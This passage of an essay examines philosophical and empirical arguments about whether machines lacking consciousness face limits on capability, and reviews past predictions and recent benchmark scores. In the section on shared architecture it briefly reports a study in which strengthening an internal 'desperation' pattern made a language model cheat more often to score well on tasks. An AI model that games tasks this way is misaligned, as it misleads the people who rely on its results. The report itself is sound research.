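Turing also thought that many claims of the form "a machine will never do X" were the argument from consciousness in disguise. When someone describes how a machine could do X, the critic objects that the method is mechanical and therefore doesn't count. Turing did see one way in which missing experiences might matter, since a machine that can't enjoy strawberries and cream may be less able to form the kind of friendship that people have with each other. This concern is closer to the trust claim than to a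 limit on intelligence.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tried to show that no test of this kind could establish understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands nothing of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something.

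Defenders of AI reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered this systems reply by imagining that he memorises all the rules and leaves the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this may only show that the part of him that speaks English doesn't understand it. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head now contains a second mind that does, an idea Searle found absurd.

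The robot reply is to connect the program to cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some link to noodles and doors. Searle responded that a camera would only send him more characters, and that by following the rules he could move the robot's arm without knowing it. He also noted that people who make this reply give up the idea he was attacking, that symbols alone are enough.

Both sides of this dispute assume that the room gives perfect answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers merely simulate thought. Transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense would not have to be strong AI, because Karnofsky defines it only by its effects on the world.

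Searle's Chinese room answers every question correctly without understanding, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus, which also lacks understanding, fails when it is asked for help with a bear attack. If such a room is possible, a machine doesn't need understanding in Searle's sense to answer as well as a person does, which counts against the claim that lacking it limits AI. The thought experiment can't show that the room is possible, because Searle assumes that somebody has written the rules.

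### A theorem about machines

The argument of the philosopher J. R. Lucas, which he published in 1961 and Penrose later developed, does predict a failure. It uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take a formal system $F$, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and suppose that it is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G_F$ that $F$ itself proves equivalent to the statement that $F$ does not prove $G_F$:

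$$F \vdash G_F \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G_F \urcorner)$$

Here $\ulcorner G_F \urcorner$ is a code number for the sentence, and $\mathrm{Prov}_F$ expresses in arithmetic that $F$ proves the sentence with that number. If $F$ proved $G_F$, it could also check that proof and so prove that $G_F$ is provable. By the equivalence, it would then prove the negation of $G_F$ as well and contradict itself. So if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G_F$, and since this is what $G_F$ states, $G_F$ is true. The argument against machines then runs:

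1. Suppose that some program can produce exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can establish. Its output is that of a formal system $F$.
2. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G_F$ is true.
3. $F$ cannot prove $G_F$.
4. She can therefore establish a truth that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Since $F$ could be any system, no program can match her.

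Penrose based his claim that awareness goes beyond computation on this supposed advantage.

The standard objection is to the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true, and $F$ can prove that conditional too. The mathematician can establish $G_F$ itself, which the program can't, only if she knows that $F$ is consistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. She may have good grounds for believing that a textbook system is consistent, but here $F$ has to capture all her own mathematical reasoning. It might be far too complicated for her to recognise, and nobody has proved that human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms he thought sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Gödel also proved that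 a consistent $F$ can't prove its own consistency, so if the mathematician is equivalent to $F$, she can't prove it either.

Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that what matters is what they can establish in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind* he added a second argument, in which a mathematician supposes that she is $F$ and trusts that her own reasoning is sound. He derived a contradiction and concluded that she could not be a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her trust in her own reasoning, since a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness runs into contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

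Turing had considered the mathematical objection in 1950, using his own theorem about computers. Let $M$ be a machine that answers yes-or-no questions. Build a second machine, $D$, that asks $M$ whether $D$ will ever answer "yes" and then does the opposite. If $M$ answers "yes", $D$ stays silent, and if $M$ answers "no", $D$ answers "yes". So $M$ must either be wrong or give no answer. Turing admitted that catching a machine out feels like a triumph, but he pointed out that people often give wrong answers too. The triumph is also over only one machine, since another may be able to answer the question that $M$ failed.

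Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have proven only a narrow limit. Each system has its own sentence that it can't prove, but it might still prove every theorem ever published. A machine that proves important new theorems therefore doesn't refute their argument, but it makes the limit matter less. To establish a limit on science or engineering, they would have to show that this work also depends on a non-computable step, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that.

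### Living brains and simulated ones

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) shares Searle's doubts about programs but bases his own on biology. Searle used the term "biological naturalism" for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of processes in the brain. Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He disagrees with computational functionalists, who believe the right computation is enough for consciousness in any material that can run it.

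In one of their best-known arguments, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. The person would behave as before, and it seems odd that her experience should fade without affecting what she does. Seth answers that such chips may be impossible. Neurons release nitric oxide, which drifts through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some electrical spikes also seem to protect the neuron from harmful chemicals, which ties its signals to its metabolism. Engineers separate software from hardware on purpose, but evolution was under no pressure to separate what a brain does from what it is made of.

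Seth's positive case starts from the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body's condition and help keep it stable, a process called homeostasis that Damasio also emphasised. Seth thinks that emotions, and perhaps all conscious experience, grow out of this regulation, which extends down to single cells that maintain themselves. He presents this as a reason to doubt that machines can be conscious, not as proof that they can't, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

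Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, so none of this implies that machines will be unintelligent. Unlike a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet, a simulated chess player does play chess, whether or not the computer feels anything.

He allows for one possible limit on capability, which he takes from the biologist Michael Levin. Some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that no computer can simulate well enough. But that limit would come from the inadequate simulation, and it would remain even if the machine were somehow conscious.

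### One architecture for both?

Intelligence and consciousness might still need the same machinery. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, accept that the two are independent in principle, but suggest that an intelligent enough system may have to be organised much as theories of consciousness describe. Many of them work at Google DeepMind. Seth is a co-author, though his own view of conscious machines is more sceptical than the paper's.

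Their main argument is that to cope with an unfamiliar situation, a system has to notice that it is unfamiliar, work out which of its abilities apply, check whether its approach is succeeding and change course if it isn't. That takes a model of the world, a model of itself and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The same features appear in leading theories of consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues make a similar case for bodily needs, which could give an agent motives that don't depend on an outside reward.

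They also point out that the animals people most confidently consider conscious, such as mammals and birds, are among the most flexible in their behaviour. This is partly circular, because people use flexible behaviour to decide which animals are conscious. Brain anatomy and responses to anaesthetics provide some independent evidence, but that evidence also relies on comparisons with humans.

Chandaria and colleagues find further support in studies of language models. In one, researchers located patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more often to score well on tasks, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it cheat less. But the researchers had found these patterns by having the model write stories, and the same pattern is active whether the emotional situation involves a character, the user or the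 model itself. The model may have learned from human writing how desperate people behave. In another study, researchers found a core of components in the middle layers of language models that carry more information together than separately. Disabling this core hurt performance much more than disabling a similar number of other components. A comparable core in the human brain breaks down under anaesthesia.

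The disabling experiment shows that integrating information helps a model perform, but it gives no evidence that experience contributes anything beyond the integration. The underlying problem, as Chandaria and colleagues concede, is that scientists identified the markers of consciousness by studying humans, who are both conscious and intelligent, so some of the markers may indicate only intelligence. The group's estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories and readings of the evidence one assumes.

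A shared architecture would also do little by itself to limit AI. If developers can build the features that intelligence needs, the machine becomes intelligent and possibly conscious as well. Capability would be limited only if some of these features required living tissue or a kind of hardware that nobody can make.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, agree that awareness and reasoning go together in animals but think that designers can separate them. By experiential awareness they mean the ability to identify a here and now, to tell the present from the past and to place oneself in it. They argue that animals need this because evolution reuses old parts. An early mammal that imagined stepping onto a branch and meeting a predator used the same visual circuits as for seeing a real one. Those circuits were already wired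 to reflexes such as fight or flight, so the animal might have jumped at its own thoughts. It needed a switch, $c$, to hold the reflexes back while it was imagining:

$$\frac{R}{P} \xrightarrow{\;c \text{ on}\;} \frac{R'}{P} \qquad\qquad \frac{R}{P} \xrightarrow{\;c \text{ off}\;} \frac{R'}{P'}$$

$R$ is the animal's reasoning, $P$ is its body, and a prime marks a change. An imagined threat changes only the reasoning when the switch is on, but the body also reacts when it is off. A designed machine has no inherited reflexes, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that it could reach any level of intelligence without experiential awareness.

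The paper's conclusion depends on an ambiguity in the term "experiential awareness". A robot that plans ahead also has to distinguish the cup it has imagined lifting from the one on the table, or it will act on things that haven't happened. If experiential awareness is only the ability to make this distinction, machines need it, and a programmer can provide it with a label. If it means felt experience, the argument hasn't shown that even animals need it, because an animal could make the distinction without feeling anything. The paper reports no experiment that would decide between the two readings.

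### What people do without awareness

Experiments can at least show what people can do with things they are unaware of. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. When asked to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O far more often than by chance. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues tested T.N., a man who had lost his visual cortex on both sides to two strokes. He walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any.

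A third patient, G.Y., bet on his guesses in a 2007 study by Navindra Persaud and colleagues. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the larger of two bets on only about half of his correct answers, so he won less money than he could have.

Some researchers doubt that these patients see nothing at all. Morten Overgaard and colleagues let one patient grade the clarity of each experience instead of answering yes or no, and the patient's accuracy rose with reported clarity. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is poor conscious vision in people who are reluctant to call it seeing.

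Whichever description is right, patients with blindsight make little use of it unless someone asks them to guess. A thirsty patient doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field, and some philosophers have taken this as evidence that starting an action requires conscious experience. Ned Block replied in 1995 that the patient lacks both the experience of seeing the glass and what he called access, the availability of the information for reasoning, speech and action. The lack of access alone might explain the behaviour. This matters for machines because a programmer can make information available to every part of a program without knowing how to produce experience.

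Healthy people also respond to things they don't notice. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which kept participants from seeing it. Participants then saw a second number and had to decide whether it was larger or smaller than 5. They answered about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. Such effects, known as priming, fade quickly. In experiments that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1996, a hidden word affected the response to a visible one only if the visible word followed within about a tenth of a second.

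More ambitious claims about unconscious thought have not held up well. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could solve subtractions such as 9 − 3 − 4 without consciously seeing them. Their evidence was that people were quicker to read out the answer afterwards. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found the evidence generally weak. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues could not reproduce a companion finding, that people grasp the meaning of whole phrases they don't consciously see.

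Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed in 2006 that people make complicated choices better without conscious thought. Their participants read about four cars, each with twelve features, and then either thought about the choice for four minutes or solved puzzles that kept them from thinking about it. Most of the distracted participants picked the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who deliberated. When Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2015 with 399 people, distraction gave no advantage. They also found that the earlier studies showing an advantage were mostly small.

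Other experiments suggest that people need awareness to link several steps. In 2009 Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene showed participants digits too briefly to see. Participants still beat chance at a single operation, such as comparing the digit with 5, but not when they had to add or subtract 2 before comparing. In a study of eye-blink conditioning, Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) sounded a tone before a puff of air to the eye. If the tone lasted until the puff, people learned to blink at it whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a silent gap of half a second or a second separated the two, only those who could describe the connection learned.

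This second result is hard to interpret because fruit flies can also learn across such a gap. Either flies are conscious or learning across the gap doesn't require consciousness. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative can do it too, which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues took in 2009 as a sign of hidden awareness. That reading assumes the disputed link between learning and awareness.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can learn from rewards without awareness. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found that participants gradually gambled more after hidden symbols that predicted a win. Lina Skora and colleagues failed to find such learning in 2021 and concluded that it requires awareness. The question is hard to settle partly because small studies easily miss weak awareness. Miguel Vadillo and colleagues (2016) pooled dozens of experiments in which people had supposedly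 learned repeated layouts of objects unconsciously. About four-fifths of the awareness tests had found nothing significant, but in the pooled data participants recognised the layouts slightly more often than chance.

A more basic problem is that hiding a stimulus also weakens the signal it sends through the brain. People may fail at two-step arithmetic with a hidden digit because the signal dies out, not because they have no experience of the digit. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham showed that researchers can partly separate experience from signal strength. They found two conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but reported seeing them less often in one than in the other. In 2015 Ai Koizumi and colleagues used a related method to vary people's confidence while keeping their accuracy the same, and found that greater confidence did not help people control their responses.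 Confidence is a rough stand-in for awareness, but this kind of design tests whether awareness itself helps more directly than hiding the stimulus does.

The human evidence therefore supports a link between awareness and flexible, multi-step thought, although the link is weaker and more disputed than either side has claimed. It doesn't show that the experience itself makes such thought possible. A computer can hold a digit in memory for as many steps as a calculation needs, so the weakness of signals that people don't consciously see is a poor guide to what an unconscious program can do.

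### Which arguments concern capability

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines by whether they concern the outputs a system produces from its inputs, the algorithm that produces them, or the system's physical makeup. Only three are in the first group. One is that consciousness needs an ability beyond computation, as Penrose believes. The others are that computers can't approximate the way a conscious being interacts with its surroundings, and that the necessary computation is too complex to carry out in practice. Four objections concern the algorithm, and seven concern physical makeup, including electromagnetic fields and the complexity of living cells.

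An objection to a machine's algorithms or materials can be correct even if the machine gives every answer a person would. The material could still limit capability by making the machine too slow or expensive, but that is a version of the efficiency claim. Jefferson's demand for feeling, Searle's Chinese room and Seth's main argument don't predict that a machine will fail at any task. Lucas and Penrose predict a failure, but their argument depends on human reasoning being consistent, which nobody has established.

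The shared-architecture hypothesis matters for capability because of functions such as noticing that a problem is unfamiliar, and researchers can test machines for these functions. A deficit that persisted through every new design and training method would be evidence of a barrier. To attribute it to a lack of consciousness, researchers would still have to show that the machine lacked experience, and not just a form of self-monitoring that engineers had yet to build.

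## The record: past claims about what machines could not do

In 1950 Alan Turing listed things people said machines would never do: be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love or do something really new. He said people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected they had reached them by induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds them ugly, limited to one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the supposed limits to small storage, since machines that could hold even a thousand digits had been rare until shortly before he wrote.

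Induction can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who has watched machines pass one supposed limit after another may conclude that they will pass them all. Past claims are still worth checking against what happened, because they failed in different ways and after different lengths of time.

### Chess and Go

In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus said that no existing program could play even decent amateur chess. This was fair, since a ten-year-old had beaten a well-known program in 1960. A popular anecdote, in which he then loses to a computer, misreports this as a claim that a computer could never play chess. His forecast was broader. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that programmers could handle only two of them. Significant progress in the other two, he argued, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the human brain.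 He put chess and Go in one of the harder areas because he thought good players notice promising moves at the edge of awareness instead of checking every possibility.

In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus lost, and a computing bulletin ran the headline "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus complained in print that he had never said a computer would not play chess. A reviewer of his 1972 book in The New York Review of Books thought he had admitted the defeat a little gracelessly, but that the ten-year-old's victory was even less worth repeating. The game showed that programs had improved and that Dreyfus was not a strong player, but not whether a digital computer could play chess at the highest level.

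Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It was a digital computer with special chess chips, and it examined around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he was wrong to infer that a machine would have to play the same way.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that programs able to beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and one might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won one game of a match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

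Hofstadter said plainly which of his beliefs had been wrong and kept revising his views, though a critic could accuse him of redefining thought as soon as a machine had done something that was supposed to require it. In 2022 he published nonsensical answers from GPT-3, an early language model, as evidence that it understood nothing. A year later he said in interviews that newer models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs about how far machines were from human thought.

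After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics pointed to Go. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and there is no simple way to calculate who is ahead, so strong players seemed to rely on intuition. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in July 1997 that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Less than nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, tasks for which players had seemed to need intuition.

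Go programs nevertheless had a weakness that no one had noticed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for positions that a leading Go program misjudged. It found a way to encircle groups of stones that the leading program did not detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A machine can therefore beat every champion in normal play and still fail in situations that its training did not cover.

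### Winograd schemas

Board games have fixed rules, so the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of everyday common sense. It uses pairs of sentences. One pair begins with "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," and the reader has to say who "they" are. In the second sentence, "advocated" replaces "feared", and the answer switches from the councilmen to the demonstrators, although the grammar stays the same. Levesque took the example from Terry Winograd and named the test after him.

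In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) designed their schemas so that the answers "cannot easily be found using selectional restrictions or statistical techniques over text corpora". Selectional restrictions are rules about which words can go together, for example that only living things eat. The best program at a 2016 contest got 58% right, compared with roughly half for guessing. By 2019, several language models with extra training on similar puzzles scored above 90%.

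Two of the test's designers, Davis and Morgenstern, co-wrote a 2023 review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, but did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. Some schemas had contained statistical hints after all. In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote roughly 44,000 new schemas and filtered out those with such hints. The best models scored at most 79% on the rest, against 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. The designers were wrong about what statistical methods could do, but the first scores above 90% had also exaggerated models' ability in the underlying skill.

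### Open conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) treated the ability to converse as a necessary condition for general AI and rejected the idea that "a Turing machine could be built that would emulate human conversational behaviour". They argued that no mathematical model fits dialogue and that data would fall short too. Conversation varies as much as human culture does, they reasoned, so no collection of examples could be large enough, and much of what speakers mean never appears in their words. They wrote that more than fifty years of attempts, from the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 to Siri and Alexa, had produced nothing close to dialogue emulation.

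The strongest evidence against this forecast comes from a Turing test whose first results appeared in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to decide which one was. The 284 participants, a mix of University of California San Diego students and people paid to take part online, played 1,023 games. Interrogators who cannot tell the difference should pick the machine as the human about half the time.

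Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56% with the same instructions. When the instructions said little more than to pass for human, GPT-4.5 got 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA, which follows simple rules, got 23%, so most interrogators were paying some attention. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 more games with a 15-minute limit. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

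A rate well above half means the interrogators were wrong about how people and machines write. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games and made small talk in 61%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models were trained on many descriptions of these things. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure humanlikeness more than intelligence.

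In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in a language with less training text. They ran games in which a judge put each question to both a person and GPT-5.2. In their final decisions, 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. The average score was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the sample is small and the 95% margin of error is about 0.33 either way. The games also averaged only five questions each, although they lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

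Both experiments tested short written exchanges with strangers. Landgrebe and Smith had already said in 2019 that Turing's version of the test was not a useful criterion. They asked for a machine that could talk about an open-ended range of topics without special effort from the human, and they were thinking mainly of speech. A pass in a text chat doesn't meet their full standard, but it does count against their argument about data, because programs trained on a finite collection of text now hold unrestricted conversations well enough to pass for people. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers that showed one gap Landgrebe and Smith might have expected. The model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

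### Optimists and their deadlines

Optimists about AI have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" and that a computer would prove an important new theorem in that time. Dreyfus ridiculed these forecasts in 1965, and he was right that they would fail. That same year Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do, but by 1985 no machine had come close.

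Turing's prediction also came true later than he expected. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not his criterion for passing. To pass, the machine had to fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o 79% of the time and GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions 64% of the time. The GPT-4.5 result met Turing's forecast about 25 years late, though people could still tell the model apart from a human.

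A later example is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously do better within five years. Programs did match specialists at some scan-reading tasks, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists well after 2021.

| Claim | Human trait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators will "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" by about 2000 | None (an optimistic forecast) | True about 25 years late, in tests that Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025 |
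| Simon and Newell, 1957: "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | None (an optimistic forecast) | Failed in 1967; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Dreyfus, 1965: progress in two areas, one of them including chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort" | Awareness of what matters | Wrong about chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
| Simon, 1965: machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" | None (an optimistic forecast) | Failed in 1985 |
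| Hofstadter, 1979: unbeatable chess programs "will not be exclusively chess players" | General intelligence | Wrong in 1997 |
| Hut, 1997: it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | Intuition | Wrong in 2016 |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012: answers "cannot easily be found" by statistics over text | Common sense | Wrong by 2019 for the original schemas |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019: no machine could "emulate human conversational behaviour" | Intentions and shared context | Wrong about short text chats by 2025; open for dialogue in full generality |

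### Why the list makes sceptics look worse than they were

A list like this one cannot give a fair success rate for sceptics. A machine can refute the claim that machines will never do something, but no event can confirm it, because a machine might still succeed later. Suppose sceptics make 100 such claims, and 70 of them are true. After fifty years, machines may have refuted 20. Anyone who counts only the settled cases will find that the sceptics were wrong every time, although most of their claims are correct. Forecasts with a deadline have the opposite problem, since they count as failures once the date passes, even if the event happens soon after.

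The bias is worse because people remember failed claims better than correct ones. They still repeat Hofstadter's remark about poetry because it is funny, but few mention Dreyfus's correct view that there would be no computer chess champion in 1967. One remedy is to choose the claims to be checked before their outcomes are known, as Rodney Brooks did in 2018 with a list of dated predictions, many of them about robots and self-driving cars.

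Turing's 1950 list of things people said machines could never do is a useful test of such claims, because he wrote it long before anyone knew the outcomes. It isn't a random sample, since he chose the items himself and meant to argue against them. Machines now clearly make mistakes and learn from experience, and some people say they have fallen in love with a chatbot. These items are about what machines do or how people respond to them. Whether machines have a sense of humour or can tell right from wrong is still in dispute, though their answers would have astonished Turing's contemporaries. No machine has as much diversity of behaviour as a person, if that includes what people do with their hands. The items about experience, such as falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream, are as open as they were in 1950, because there is no agreed way to test them.

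### What the latest scores measure

AI scores in mathematics have recently risen faster than many of these older disputes would suggest. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. Its Tier 4 contains research-level problems that can take an expert weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, scored 97.6% on the corrected tier, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not strictly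 comparable, but errors on that scale cannot explain why the earlier score was only about 5%.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player learns something new. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to find out by trial what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% among the models available when the test was released in March 2026. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that used memory-management features designed at OpenAI, so the result depends heavily on the software as well as the model. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

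Landgrebe and Smith argue that such scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. Models train on so much of the web that their training data may include the test questions, a problem called contamination. In one study they cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some models could guess the hidden option, which is hard to explain unless those models had seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. Companies can also test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

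Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, on which the best models scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official answers from memory.

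Memorising answers inflates a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, were flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%. The flaws make the benchmark useless for comparing the best models, but only contamination shows that those models are worse programmers than their scores suggest.

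Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is harder to find online. Leading models scored about 23% when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from contamination. They also don't claim that faulty benchmarks prove their thesis, since a faulty benchmark cannot show that an ability is absent.

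Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on hidden, continually renewed tests can still be checked. ARC-AGI-3 tests it fairly directly, because the environments used for official scores are kept private. The rise in scores from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months counts against the prediction. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers can practise on the public environments, which come from the same designers and may call for similar tricks. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the hidden environments are too much like the public ones to count as new. But if they say this of every test on which machines do well, no result could count against their prediction.

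FrontierMath provides weaker evidence on this point. OpenAI paid for much of the collection and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held some back. A high score from an OpenAI model would be more convincing if nobody at the company could have seen the questions.

Open problems avoid this difficulty, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to judge how many of the results matter. A collection of successes also doesn't show how often the model failed. But if even a few important results hold up, contamination cannot explain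 them. A defender of a barrier claim would then have to argue that new mathematics doesn't require the trait machines are said to lack, as Hofstadter argued about chess.

Most research cannot be checked as decisively as a mathematical proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The model's agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly because the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, and developers have released stronger models since July. The failures are still informative because the work took place entirely on computers, where agents without bodies had access to everything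 the task required. Dreyfus would have said the agents lacked a sense of what matters. Better results from later models, still without bodies, would count against him.

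## Experiments: what can be learned about the physical world from text?

Mathematical proofs and computer programs consist of symbols, so success with them is weak evidence that a machine knows anything about colours, distances or weights. Embodiment theories predict that a learner that has only words should lack the knowledge that others get through their senses. Psychologists have tested this prediction on people born blind, and computer scientists on language models.

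### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that a blind man who hears that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" for the name of their texture. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people blind from birth to judge how similar colours are, using only the colours' names. Their judgments followed much the same pattern as those of sighted people, with red close to orange and far from green. Colour has no counterpart in touch or sound, so they had probably learned these similarities from the way other people talk.

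The relations among colours form a compact system, but knowing which things have which colours takes many separate facts. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested knowledge of such facts in 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed closely on shape (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and texture (0.77), but much less on colour (0.35). Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, while blind participants formed no such groups.

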